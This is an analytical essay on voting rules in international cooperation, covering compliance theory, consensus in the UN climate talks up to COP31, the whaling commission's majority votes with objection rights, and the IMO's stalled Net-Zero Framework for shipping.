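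Schneider and Slantchev cite the IMF and the World Bank as organisations that work somewhat like this. An agent can lend money that governments have already paid in, but it cannot pass a national law or direct a country's police. Delegation is therefore most useful where the organisation can do the work itself. Even then, a government that expects to oppose most decisions has little reason to pay in.

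### Compliance with shallow and deep agreements

These conditions might seem too pessimistic if most states keep most of their agreements. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) argues that anyone trying to improve compliance should assume that states tend to comply. Reassessing the pros and cons of every obligation takes a lot of work, so officials normally follow a rule once it exists. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they accept that treaties are binding law.

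Chayes and Chayes did not think anyone could prove with statistics that states tend to comply with their international obligations. They asked how a researcher should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They argued that states often break rules without deliberately choosing to. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the means to carry it out, or economic and social conditions may change in ways the government cannot control. On this view, clearer rules, technical and financial help, and better information usually work better than punishment.

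Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that compliance may be high because states choose agreements that are easy to keep. They gave the analogy of a school official who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after losing 75% of their rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music. The equivalent of musical difficulty for a treaty is its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

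Downs and colleagues modeled two countries that would each set a tariff of 100% without an agreement. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the threat of suspending the agreement for two periods can sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

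Their historical evidence is mixed but gives the argument some support. They cite research finding that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals largely codified cuts that countries were already prepared to make. In trade, governments strengthened the procedures for punishing violations when they took on deeper commitments in the Uruguay Round.

Some violations also look deliberate. While Japan and Italy were parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, each had a cruiser that was 20% larger than announced. Neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity convincingly explains this.

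Arms control at the end of the Cold War is harder to fit into the argument. The START treaty cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40% without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the treaty may not have been as deep as it looks, because the Soviet political system was changing so much. They may be right, but any estimate of depth depends heavily on guessing what states would otherwise have done.

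The two views can also apply to the same case. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little effect. A new treaty then required separate ballast tanks, and almost all tankers complied. Inspectors could easily check for the tanks, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The case does not show how well either measure would have worked alone.

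Neither view gives much reason to expect outvoted states to comply as readily as states that accepted an agreement. Chayes and Chayes are optimistic about compliance partly because negotiations accommodate each party's interests. They wrote that if violations are endemic, the original bargain probably did not reflect the interests of those living under it. Outvoted governments often make this complaint. Majority voting also allows deeper decisions, which give dissenters more to gain by not complying.

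The remedy for non-compliance depends on the reason for it. Training and money can help a willing government that lacks inspectors, but they will do little to persuade a government that is able to carry out the decision and does not want to.

### Acting without the dissenters

Downs and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of committed states might sometimes achieve deeper cooperation than a large one. This is possible only if the group can make progress without the rest. In an extension of their model, Maggi and Morelli considered actions that become more valuable as more members join but do not need all of them. If δ is too low for majority rule, the members who voted in favour can still go ahead if there are enough of them to make the action worthwhile.

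This result assumes that outsiders receive little of the benefit, as when the United Kingdom stayed out of the euro. If outsiders benefit anyway, as they do from cleaner air, even states that support the agreement may be tempted to leave the work to others.

The best decision rule for the five emitters depends on whether cuts help when only some of them take part. Each emits 100 units, and their governments would vote for cuts of up to 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, respectively. The table assumes that those who vote for a cut carry it out and those who vote against it do nothing.

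| Votes needed | Cut adopted | Reduction on paper | Delivered if partial participation helps | Delivered if success needs everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 10% | 50 units | 50 units | 50 units |
| Four of five | 20% | 100 units | 80 units | nothing |
| Three of five | 30% | 150 units | 90 units | nothing |

When partial participation helps, the three-state majority cuts 90 units even though the other two countries ignore its decision, while Underdal's least ambitious program cuts 50. The total would rise to 120 units if the two dissenters made the 10% and 20% cuts they would have voted for.

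If factories moved to the dissenting countries and raised emissions there by 40 units, the majority's advantage would disappear. The three supporters might also cut less once they saw the other two doing nothing, since they had voted for a cut that all five would share.

When an agreement succeeds only if every state complies, either dissenter can make it fail, and the majority decision achieves nothing. An agreement to keep a dangerous technology from being developed anywhere can have this structure, as some proposed limits on advanced AI do, because one capable state outside it may be enough to defeat its purpose. Unanimity then achieves more, however modest the agreement, because it is the only rule in the table that leaves no dissenters.

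Many problems fall between these extremes, and the size of the dissenters can then matter more than their number. If the two reluctant countries emitted 300 units each instead of 100, a 30% cut by the other three would still reduce emissions by 90 units. A unanimous 10% cut would now also reduce them by 90, and by more than the majority's cut if the dissenters were even larger.

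## The UN climate talks: consensus without an agreed voting rule

Diplomats from almost every country meet each year under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. At these meetings, called conferences of the parties (COPs), they take nearly all their decisions by consensus. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) explains that consensus applies by default, because the parties could not agree on another rule.

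The first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, had to adopt rules of procedure, and under the convention it could do so only by consensus. The secretariat based its draft on earlier UN practice. Under draft Rule 42, parties would first seek consensus on matters of substance and, as a last resort, could decide by a two-thirds majority vote.

Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to the vote. Lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry advised them, sometimes by passing notes to delegates during meetings. Germany and a group of small island states had already proposed treaties with binding emission targets. Two lawyers writing at the time, Oberthür and Ott, concluded that the oil exporters wanted to be able to block any such treaty.

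A separate dispute about money made a compromise harder. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, wanted consensus on financial decisions, while developing countries wanted to vote on them. Many delegates were ready to require a double majority, one among donors and one among recipients, but the United States and some EU countries refused. Ronneberg, quoted in Scoop's *Mixed responses to PNG’s call for voting at Cancun*, instead recalled that developed countries demanded a double majority and developing countries rejected it. The oil exporters then proposed a three-quarters majority for every decision, including those on finance. Donors could never accept this because they would always be outvoted.

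Without an agreed voting rule, the parties had to decide by consensus. This reversion rule favoured the oil exporters, because states that wanted consensus only had to keep refusing to accept a voting rule. Since 1995 the parties have applied the draft rules "with the exception of draft rule 42", which covers voting (UNFCCC document, 1996).

Parties can still vote on some questions, such as points of order and who holds office, and the convention allows a three-quarters majority to adopt amendments. But parties avoid voting even on these questions. In Berlin, they chose Bonn as the seat of the secretariat through three rounds of secret balloting, which the chair insisted on calling an "informal confidential survey".

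### Objections that chairs overruled

The parties have never defined consensus for these talks, so in practice the chair decides whether an objection is enough to stop a decision.

At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, a smaller group of governments negotiated the Copenhagen Accord, which six countries openly opposed. The conference only "took note" of the accord, so it had no formal standing as a COP decision. More than 140 countries later associated themselves with it, and many submitted emission targets.

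A year later in Cancún, Bolivia objected that a package containing much of the accord was too weak. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, replied that consensus "does not mean that one country has the right of veto" and declared the package adopted, to cheers. *Unanimity or standing aside?* (Rietig, Peringer and colleagues, 2023) links the wide support for her ruling to the months she had spent consulting every party. Bolivia called the decision a betrayal of the UN's core values and said it would take the matter to the International Court of Justice, but never did. It stayed in the talks and later joined the Paris Agreement.

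Russia's response to being overruled did more damage. In Doha in 2012, the parties were extending the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine opposed new restrictions on emission allowances, including the large surpluses they had built up after their economies shrank in the 1990s. The conference president, Abdullah al-Attiyah of Qatar, brought down the gavel to adopt the extension while Russia was asking to speak. He did not call a vote, although the rules for amendments allowed the extension to be adopted by a three-quarters majority.

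At the next talks, in Bonn in June 2013, Russia demanded a new agenda item on how the parties take decisions. The dispute stopped the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, which prepares much of the COP's work, from doing any business all session. When developing countries challenged a ruling by the chair, the chair called a show of hands. Many delegations abstained, and Depledge thinks many probably did not know what to do. Russia got its item at the COP in Warsaw that November, and the parties have discussed it every year since with almost no result.

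Belarus and Ukraine had emission targets under the Doha amendment, but neither had accepted it when it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. A vote would not have changed this, because each state had to accept the amendment for itself.

Nicaragua asked to speak before the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015, but the conference president, Laurent Fabius of France, let it speak only afterwards. Nicaragua considered the agreement too weak and did not join until October 2017.

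In Baku in November 2024, the president of the talks, Mukhtar Babayev of Azerbaijan, gavelled through a finance goal for developed countries to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. India's delegate then objected, saying that India had asked to speak before the adoption and that the process was stage-managed. Bolivia, Cuba and Nigeria also criticised the decision, but it stood.

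India stayed in the talks and pursued the issue through the agenda. In June 2025, the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group that includes India and Bolivia, held up the start of work in Bonn while it pressed for an agenda item on developed countries' legal duty to provide finance. That year's COP, in Belém, Brazil, created a two-year work programme on climate finance that covers this duty.

In most of these cases, the chair overruled states whose cooperation was not needed to implement the decision. Bolivia and Nicaragua emit little, and nobody expected India to pay towards the Baku goal. Russia is a large emitter, but it had already refused a new Kyoto target. Of the overruled states, only Belarus and Ukraine had obligations to carry out, and they did not accept them.

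Chairs have given way to other objections. Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States kept the 2018 COP from "welcoming" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. In 2021, objections mainly from China, India and South Africa changed a "phaseout" of coal to a "phase down". These examples suggest that chairs are more likely to treat an objection as a veto when it comes from a powerful state. But there are too few examples to establish a rule, and chairs also had to judge how close each conference was to collapse.

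Rietig and colleagues argue that such discretion has saved important agreements but reduced predictability and trust. They think Russia's obstruction in 2013 may have been retaliation for its treatment in Doha. They propose instead that chairs routinely ask objectors to "stand aside", which means putting a disagreement on record and letting the decision pass. The chair would first ask whether the others had properly considered the objector's concerns, and then whether the objection was serious enough to stop everyone else. This needs no change to the rules and would give a government a way to save face, but they accept that it could not stop one that is determined to obstruct.

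### Binding targets and self-set targets

The Kyoto Protocol set a legally binding limit for each industrialised country, averaging about 5% below 1990 emissions over 2008–2012. The United States accepted a 7% cut at the conference, which adopted the text by consensus. Five months earlier, however, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set no comparable limits for developing countries. President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Consensus at the conference therefore did not secure the Senate approval that the United States, then the largest emitter, needed to ratify the protocol.

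The American refusal also meant that the protocol could not take effect without Russia. To enter into force, it needed ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36% and Russia for 17%, so the other countries could not reach 55% on their own. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry into the WTO.

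Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol but later withdrew. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it, and the government estimated that buying enough credits to comply would cost C$14 billion. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30% of the shortfall as a penalty. Canada gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the first period ended.

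All the countries that stayed bound by their targets met them, some by buying credits. Many former communist countries had met theirs before the targets took effect, because their emissions had collapsed along with their industry. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern of high compliance where a target required little and withdrawal where it required a lot.

Governments took the opposite approach in Paris and let each party write its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution. Each party is legally required to submit a plan every five years and pursue measures towards it, but not to achieve its target. A reluctant state can therefore remain a party while promising little. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted their latest plans, according to a draft decision in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The United States has nevertheless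 left twice, most recently in January 2026.

For the five emitters in the earlier example, self-set targets could reduce emissions by more than a unanimous 10% cut. If each country made the largest cut it would have voted for, from 10% to 50%, the total cut would be 150 units instead of 50. But each would have voted for that cut on the basis that all five would make it, and a government that expects the others to do little has reason to offer less.

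The pledges fall well short of the agreed goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the gap every year. In its October 2026 report, partly reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP concludes that the world will now exceed 1.5°C. On the most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The new pledges would cut them by 11–15% if governments carried them out in full.

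Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports UNEP's estimates of warming by the end of the century as 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fulfil their pledges. The gap between policies and pledges accounts for only 0.2°C. Warming would exceed even a 2°C limit by 0.6°C with the pledges fulfilled, so most of the shortfall comes from what governments offered. But the deadlines for the new pledges are still years away, and governments may fall further short of them than current policies suggest.

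The Paris approach may still have achieved something. The same draft decision contrasts the 2.6°C estimate with some pre-agreement projections of more than 4°C. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but it notes that solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Some of the improvement would probably have come without any treaty.

### Proposals for majority voting

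Papua New Guinea and Mexico made the most serious attempt to introduce voting. In May 2011, they proposed getting around the deadlock over Rule 42 by amending Articles 7 and 18 of the UNFCCC to include a voting rule in the treaty itself. Amending the convention required only three quarters of the votes, while adopting the rules of procedure required consensus. They submitted a revised proposal that December.

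The proposal had a legal weakness, because the amendment would take effect only after three quarters of the parties had accepted it, and only for parties that had done so. Some countries might therefore have been subject to majority decisions while others were not. The Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol needed acceptance from the same share of that protocol's parties and took eight years to get it. On the political side, the Associated Press (2011) reported "Herculean obstacles" from large and small countries that wanted to keep their power to block decisions. The proposal never came close to a vote, and the parties have not discussed it since 2018.

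Calls for voting have grown again in recent years. In 2023, Al Gore, the former US vice-president, called the absence of a voting rule "absurd, ridiculous and offensive". In June 2025, more than 200 civil society groups asked for majority decisions where consensus fails. Grist reports that Christiana Figueres, who led the UN climate secretariat when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, has also suggested voting. Grist itself doubts whether voting is possible and how much it would solve.

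Several governments took up the idea at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026), a campaigner's blog that quotes the daily *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, records their positions. Tuvalu asked for a working group on the voting options. The Environmental Integrity Group, which includes Mexico and Switzerland, wanted to adopt the draft rules, including the voting rule. The Arab Group replied that consensus was "the only way forward".

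Panama went further. Carbon Brief's *Panama will ‘formally object to’ COP31 outcome* (2026) reports that the country threatened to block any outcome that failed to meet eight demands, one of which was to decide by simple majority when consensus is impossible.

Opponents of reform did not want the conference even to record progress on it. *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks* (Kung, 2026) describes the Turkish and Australian presidency's consultations on the negotiating process. The United Kingdom, speaking for a group of developed countries, said it had heard "strong convergences", while Egypt and India said there were none. Russia, which had blocked a session in 2013 to get decision-making discussed, complained that reform was taking up too much time.

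### The Antalya conference

COP31 ended on 22 November, two days late, without adopting its main political text, the Antalya Pact. According to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), it was the first COP since 2009 to end without an overall agreement. Saudi Arabia, other oil exporters and Russia refused any wording on fossil fuels. The presidency removed such wording but kept passages promoting carbon capture, which could allow countries to go on burning fossil fuels. The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama and several island states then rejected the revised text.

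The oil exporters thus used the consensus rule to prevent anything stronger than the 2023 Dubai decision, which called on countries to transition away from fossil fuels, while their opponents used it to prevent a text that they saw as a retreat. The Dubai decision still stands, which is the outcome Tsebelis's theory predicts when veto players want to move in opposite directions. According to Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #7*, Haitham Al Ghais, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, pointed out that oil producers had been willing to accept the rejected text and that it referred to the Dubai decision in full.

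It is unclear who would have won a vote. The European Parliament counts more than 130 parties that refused the draft. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) dispute a similar figure in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. They report that the EU claimed 130 supporters for including a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but that groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support including it. They rely partly on unnamed sources and blame the EU for the collapse.

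The two accounts imply different results if the countries had voted. With all 197 voting, a two-thirds majority would be 132, so even 130 supporters could not have added the fossil fuel wording. They would easily have reached a simple majority, which is 99. But if Chatterjee and Kung are right, many developing countries were prepared to accept the pact without that wording, so a simple majority might have adopted it in that form. Panama and Vanuatu, which want to stop a few states from being able to block decisions, would then have been among those outvoted.

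The main argument against voting is that large emitters would not carry out decisions they had opposed. How much this matters depends on who has to act. A COP vote for a transition away from fossil fuels would not have obliged Saudi Arabia to pump less oil, since each country writes its own plan under the Paris Agreement, and a vote on finance could not make donors pay. But the COP also sets up funds, reporting systems and work programmes that can function without every country's help. Depledge adds that COP decisions increasingly serve as signals to governments and investors. A clear majority statement might influence them more than a vague unanimous one, although they would notice if the largest producers had voted against it.

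Parties at COP31 did not agree on the agenda item about decision-making, so the way the conference decides did not change. The item moves automatically to the next COP, in 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that, according to the presidency, parties agreed on 36 agenda items, including climate finance and adaptation. In the closing session, Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, spoke of "scope to improve, modernise and reform" the process.

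Some governments are working together without waiting for the rest. More than 80 countries joined a call at the 2025 COP for a plan, or "roadmap", to leave fossil fuels, according to C2ES. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the coalitions behind such roadmaps grew in Antalya. About 80 countries also signed a pledge there that electricity will supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035.

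Such groups can reduce emissions on their own, but both initiatives are voluntary, and the largest oil exporters have little reason to join a plan to end the use of their product. The electrification pledge also does not define clean electricity, as the European Parliament notes, so a country could count power from new coal plants towards the target.

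## Whaling and shipping: majority votes with a right to object

In some organisations, members vote on questions that the climate talks leave to consensus, and a state that loses a vote can then exempt itself from the decision. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has worked this way since the 1940s. Governments created it under a 1946 convention intended to conserve whale stocks so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. The IWC's binding rules, such as catch limits and closed areas, are in an annex to the convention called the Schedule. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), changing the Schedule requires three quarters of the votes, while other resolutions need a simple majority.

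A three-quarters majority is hard to reach. In 1980, the Seychelles and the United States proposed a ban on killing sperm whales. Fourteen members voted for it, six voted against it, and four abstained, so it received 70% of the votes cast. Canada was the only country without a whaling industry to vote against the ban, which would have passed with Canada's support, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*.

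By July 1982, participating members had increased from 24 to 37, and most of the newcomers did not hunt whales. The members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, for a moratorium on all commercial whaling. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* lists the seven opponents as Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil. Spain, the only other whaling country, did not vote against it. The majority was 78% of the votes cast, and the moratorium would have failed if two supporters had switched sides.

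The decision set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, which gave the industry more than three years to wind down. The commission also promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and to consider setting new limits then.

### Who objected to the moratorium

A member has 90 days to object to a change in the Schedule. If any member objects, the others get more time to decide whether to object too, so a government need not accept a limit before it knows whether its competitors have accepted it.

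Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had also voted against it but let the deadline for objecting pass, so the moratorium bound them. Peru gave up its objection in 1983. In exchange, according to a newspaper report from that year in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, Peru could keep its existing quota of Bryde's whales for 1984 and take slightly fewer in 1985.

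American pressure changed the position of the remaining objectors. Under US law, if the government certified that a country was undermining the IWC, the president could ban imports of that country's fish. Another law required the government to cut the country's fishing quota in US waters by at least half. A country could face both penalties even if it had lawfully objected.

Japan had a large fishing fleet off Alaska. In 1984 it agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to certify it. Conservation groups sued to force the government to impose the penalties immediately, but the Supreme Court upheld the agreement 5 to 4 in 1986. Japan then withdrew its objection. The United States certified Norway that year, and Norway announced that it would suspend commercial whaling after the 1987 season, though it kept its objection. The Soviet Union, which had already lost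 half its fishing quota, stopped commercial whaling in 1987.

The threats became less effective over time. American boats took over the fishing grounds off Alaska, so the United States soon had little fishing access left to withhold from Japan. When Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, the US government certified it again, but President Clinton did not impose sanctions. Norway has hunted under its 1982 objection ever since.

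### Research permits, withdrawal and re-entry

Japan no longer had an objection to rely on, so it used a different exemption. The whaling convention lets a government license its own nationals to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan began doing so in the Antarctic in the 1987–88 season. It killed hundreds of whales a year under these permits and sold the meat. The Los Angeles Times article *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium* reports that IWC members passed resolutions in 1989 criticising the research hunts of Japan, Norway and Iceland. The members could not revoke the permits.

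Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 over its Antarctic whaling programme. The court ruled in 2014 that the programme's scientific aims did not justify the number of whales Japan killed, and ordered Japan to stop. Japan ended the programme and announced a new one with a smaller catch in 2015. The judgment forced Japan to comply with the terms of the research exemption but did not remove the exemption.

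In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have allowed commercial whaling of abundant species again. The package needed three quarters of the votes and lost by 27 to 41, according to Humane Society International. Japan left the IWC the following year, which freed it from the moratorium, and now hunts commercially in its own waters. When it left, it also ended its Antarctic hunt, which had caused the most conflict.

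Iceland had missed the deadline for objecting. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, which gave it the same exemption 20 years late. To make its return more acceptable, Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006. Sweden still protested that the reservation raised "serious doubts", according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The 90-day deadline would have little effect if every member could leave and return on these terms, but Iceland spent ten years outside the commission, and no other member has copied it.

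### What the moratorium achieved

Most of the decline in whaling came before the moratorium, because whalers had killed so many whales that several stocks collapsed and because the IWC was lowering its limits. They killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. By 1986, when the ban took effect, the annual catch was down to 6,718, according to the data company Statista.

In 1981–82, the last season before the moratorium vote, whalers from Japan, the Soviet Union and Brazil killed 8,008 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere, according to Statistics Norway. In 2023, the worldwide catch of all the species that the IWC regulates was 1,213. Countries outside the commission took 294 of these. Another 550 were caught under objections or reservations, or in breach of the rules. Most of the remaining 369 came from subsistence hunts by indigenous communities, which the moratorium allows.

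The 844 whales in the first two groups equal about a tenth of the minke catch in that one hemisphere before the vote. But the exemptions have allowed a large total catch over the whole period. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), which campaigns against whaling, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986, or over 1,100 a year.

Falling demand explains part of the decline. Whale meat was an important food in Japan after the Second World War, but few people there now eat it regularly. Norway allows its whalers to kill more than 1,000 minke whales a year, and in recent years they have taken less than half of that, according to IFAW's *Commercial Whaling Opposition*. Norway's objection exempts it from the moratorium, so something else must be keeping the catch below the quota. Icelanders do not eat fin whale, and the Animal Welfare Institute reports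 that Iceland's hunt supplies a small market in Japan. If whale meat had remained popular, the catch could have been much larger under the same exemptions.

The moratorium has nevertheless lasted, because the three-quarters rule that made it hard to adopt also makes it hard to lift. In 1994 the IWC accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catch limits, but never used it because members could not agree on an inspection scheme. In 2006 supporters of whaling won a narrow majority for a declaration on "normalizing" the commission, but they had far too few votes to change the Schedule. At the 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a path back to commercial whaling. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that delegates withdrew the proposal on the last day. A proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary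 failed again at the same meeting. The sanctuary has had majority support before, but a minority of more than a quarter can block it.

Whaling governments complain that they agreed to a commission for managing whaling, and that the majority turned a temporary pause into a permanent ban. Japan withdrew, as one would expect from Maggi and Morelli's model when a member keeps losing on the same question. Norway has lost just as consistently but has stayed, probably partly because its objection lets it set its own quota, so membership restricts it little.

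### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also combines majority voting with a right to object. States amend the technical annexes of MARPOL, its main treaty on pollution from ships, in the Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC). An amendment needs a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.

Once adopted, an amendment normally takes effect through tacit acceptance, where a government that doesn't object is counted as accepting it. Under the alternative, explicit acceptance, an amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage, have formally accepted it. A slow or indifferent government therefore delays an amendment under explicit acceptance but helps it take effect under tacit acceptance.

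| | IWC Schedule | MARPOL annexes under tacit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for adoption | Three quarters | Two thirds |
| Time to object | 90 days, longer if another member objects | At least 10 months |
| Effect of one objection | Exempts that state | Exempts that state |
| Effect of many objections | The decision still binds the other members | The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or parties with half of world tonnage |

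An amendment comes into force six months after the parties are deemed to have accepted it, so the process takes at least 16 months. Shipowners know the date in advance and can order fuel and equipment for it. In *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), the shipowners' association BIMCO describes tacit acceptance as the IMO's normal practice for the past 50 years.

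The tonnage rule gives some small countries great influence. Many shipowners register their vessels abroad, and ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands make up more than 40% of world tonnage. With a few allies, these three countries could block an amendment that nearly every other state had voted for.

### The Net-Zero Framework in 2025

IMO members agreed in 2023 to bring shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by or around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was the main measure for achieving this. It would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes and set two limits, one stricter than the other, on a ship's emissions per unit of energy used. A ship that missed a limit would have to make up the difference, mainly by buying units from a new IMO fund. The fund would help developing countries and reward ships that used very clean fuels.

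The MEPC approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Supporters had 80% of the votes cast, above the two thirds they would need for adoption, but made up only 61% of the states taking part. Pacific island states, which had wanted a flat charge on all emissions, were among those that abstained. The United States had walked out of the talks before the vote, warning that it might respond with "reciprocal measures".

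American officials then made the warnings more specific. In August, four members of President Trump's cabinet called the framework a global carbon tax and said they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it passed (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). Shortly before the October meeting, the government listed measures it was considering against supporters, including port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, an analysis by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes these events.

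At that meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching the framework to explicit acceptance, according to the trade publication Riviera. The change could have kept the framework from taking effect even after a successful vote. The draft's fixed dates, such as the start of monitoring in January 2028, assumed tacit acceptance, and nobody could say whether or when enough governments would formally accept the framework.

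Delegates never voted on the change. Singapore suggested a delay, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on adjourning for a year. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. According to CIMAC (2025), an association of engine makers, Greece and Cyprus had supported the framework in April but now abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. China and India voted for the delay.

Accounts differ on whether the framework could have passed. Offshore Energy, a trade news site, reported that a clear majority of the countries present supported adoption. But if the same 106 states had voted on the framework itself, it would have needed 71 votes. Only 49 had voted to continue, so at least 22 of the other 57 would have had to vote for it. Some of those 57 may have supported the framework but wanted more time. The Maritime Executive, another trade publication, reported that supporters feared they would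 not win with enough authority, partly because states with more than half of world tonnage could overturn the result.

The framework probably lost some votes because of the American threats, since several governments changed position in six months while the text stayed the same. There were also other causes. BIMCO thought support was already unimpressive in April, and some governments doubted that MARPOL was the right treaty for collecting large sums of money. Shipowners also worried that the required fuels would be scarce and expensive. The voting record alone does not show which governments feared retaliation and which had second thoughts.

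### The negotiations in 2026

Supporters spent the next year trying to rebuild the majority without giving up the framework's main elements. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework was still largely intact after talks that ended in September 2026, despite efforts by the United States and oil producers to weaken it. In November, most of the governments that spoke in a working group still favoured its basic design, but the group did not agree on a text. Some delegations argued that MARPOL's air pollution annex could not include compulsory payments.

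The MEPC met in London from 30 November to 4 December. Its members had planned to resume the adjourned session on the last day and vote on adoption. On the opening day, the IMO gave the last day to the ordinary meeting instead, which ruled out a vote (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)). The United States kept up its pressure. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the head of the US shipping regulator had threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of countries that supported the measures. Large flag states also joined the opposition.

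IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision could make the next steps harder, because governments still have to write guidelines and set up systems for certifying fuels (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The same concern keeps WTO members from voting. It matters less if the remaining opponents would not help with those steps anyway, or if they are using the search for unity to delay.

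The meeting instead produced a three-page outline for new rules that would weaken the framework in several ways. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a single emissions limit would at first replace the two limits, then split into two at a later date that the outline does not specify. Shipping companies could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option. One delegate warned that small island states would benefit last because shipowners would choose the projects with the best returns.

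Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, with compliance starting in January 2030, two years later than under the original plan. Members will discuss a new text in the spring, ending with a one-day committee session on 8 April 2027. The MEPC meets again from 11 to 14 October and may then resume the adjourned session on the 15th. The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions* quotes Dominguez as calling the outline "tangible progress", but he stressed that it was not agreed text.

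The concessions have not secured a majority. Tonga fears they only postpone the main disputes until the next session, and Tuvalu says it may take the matter to the International Court of Justice. Governments that wanted a stronger measure than the original framework might not vote for a weaker one, even if some of the framework's former opponents do.

### Why the right to object did not satisfy the United States

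In whaling, the right to object made it easier for the majority to act. Norway could vote against the moratorium, lose and continue hunting, so it had less reason to obstruct the vote or leave the whaling commission. The United States could exempt itself in a similar way under MARPOL, but it still tried to prevent adoption.

An objection under MARPOL would protect ships registered in the United States, which make up a very small part of the world fleet. Foreign ships carry most American trade, and they would have passed on the framework's costs whether or not the United States objected. The cabinet members complained in their statement about these costs to consumers, and about rules that would disadvantage American gas and biofuels. Whaling was different because the Norwegians who stood to lose from the moratorium were whalers, and Norway's exemption covered them completely. A right to object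 can therefore make a majority decision tolerable only if the exemption removes most of the harm that the dissenter fears.

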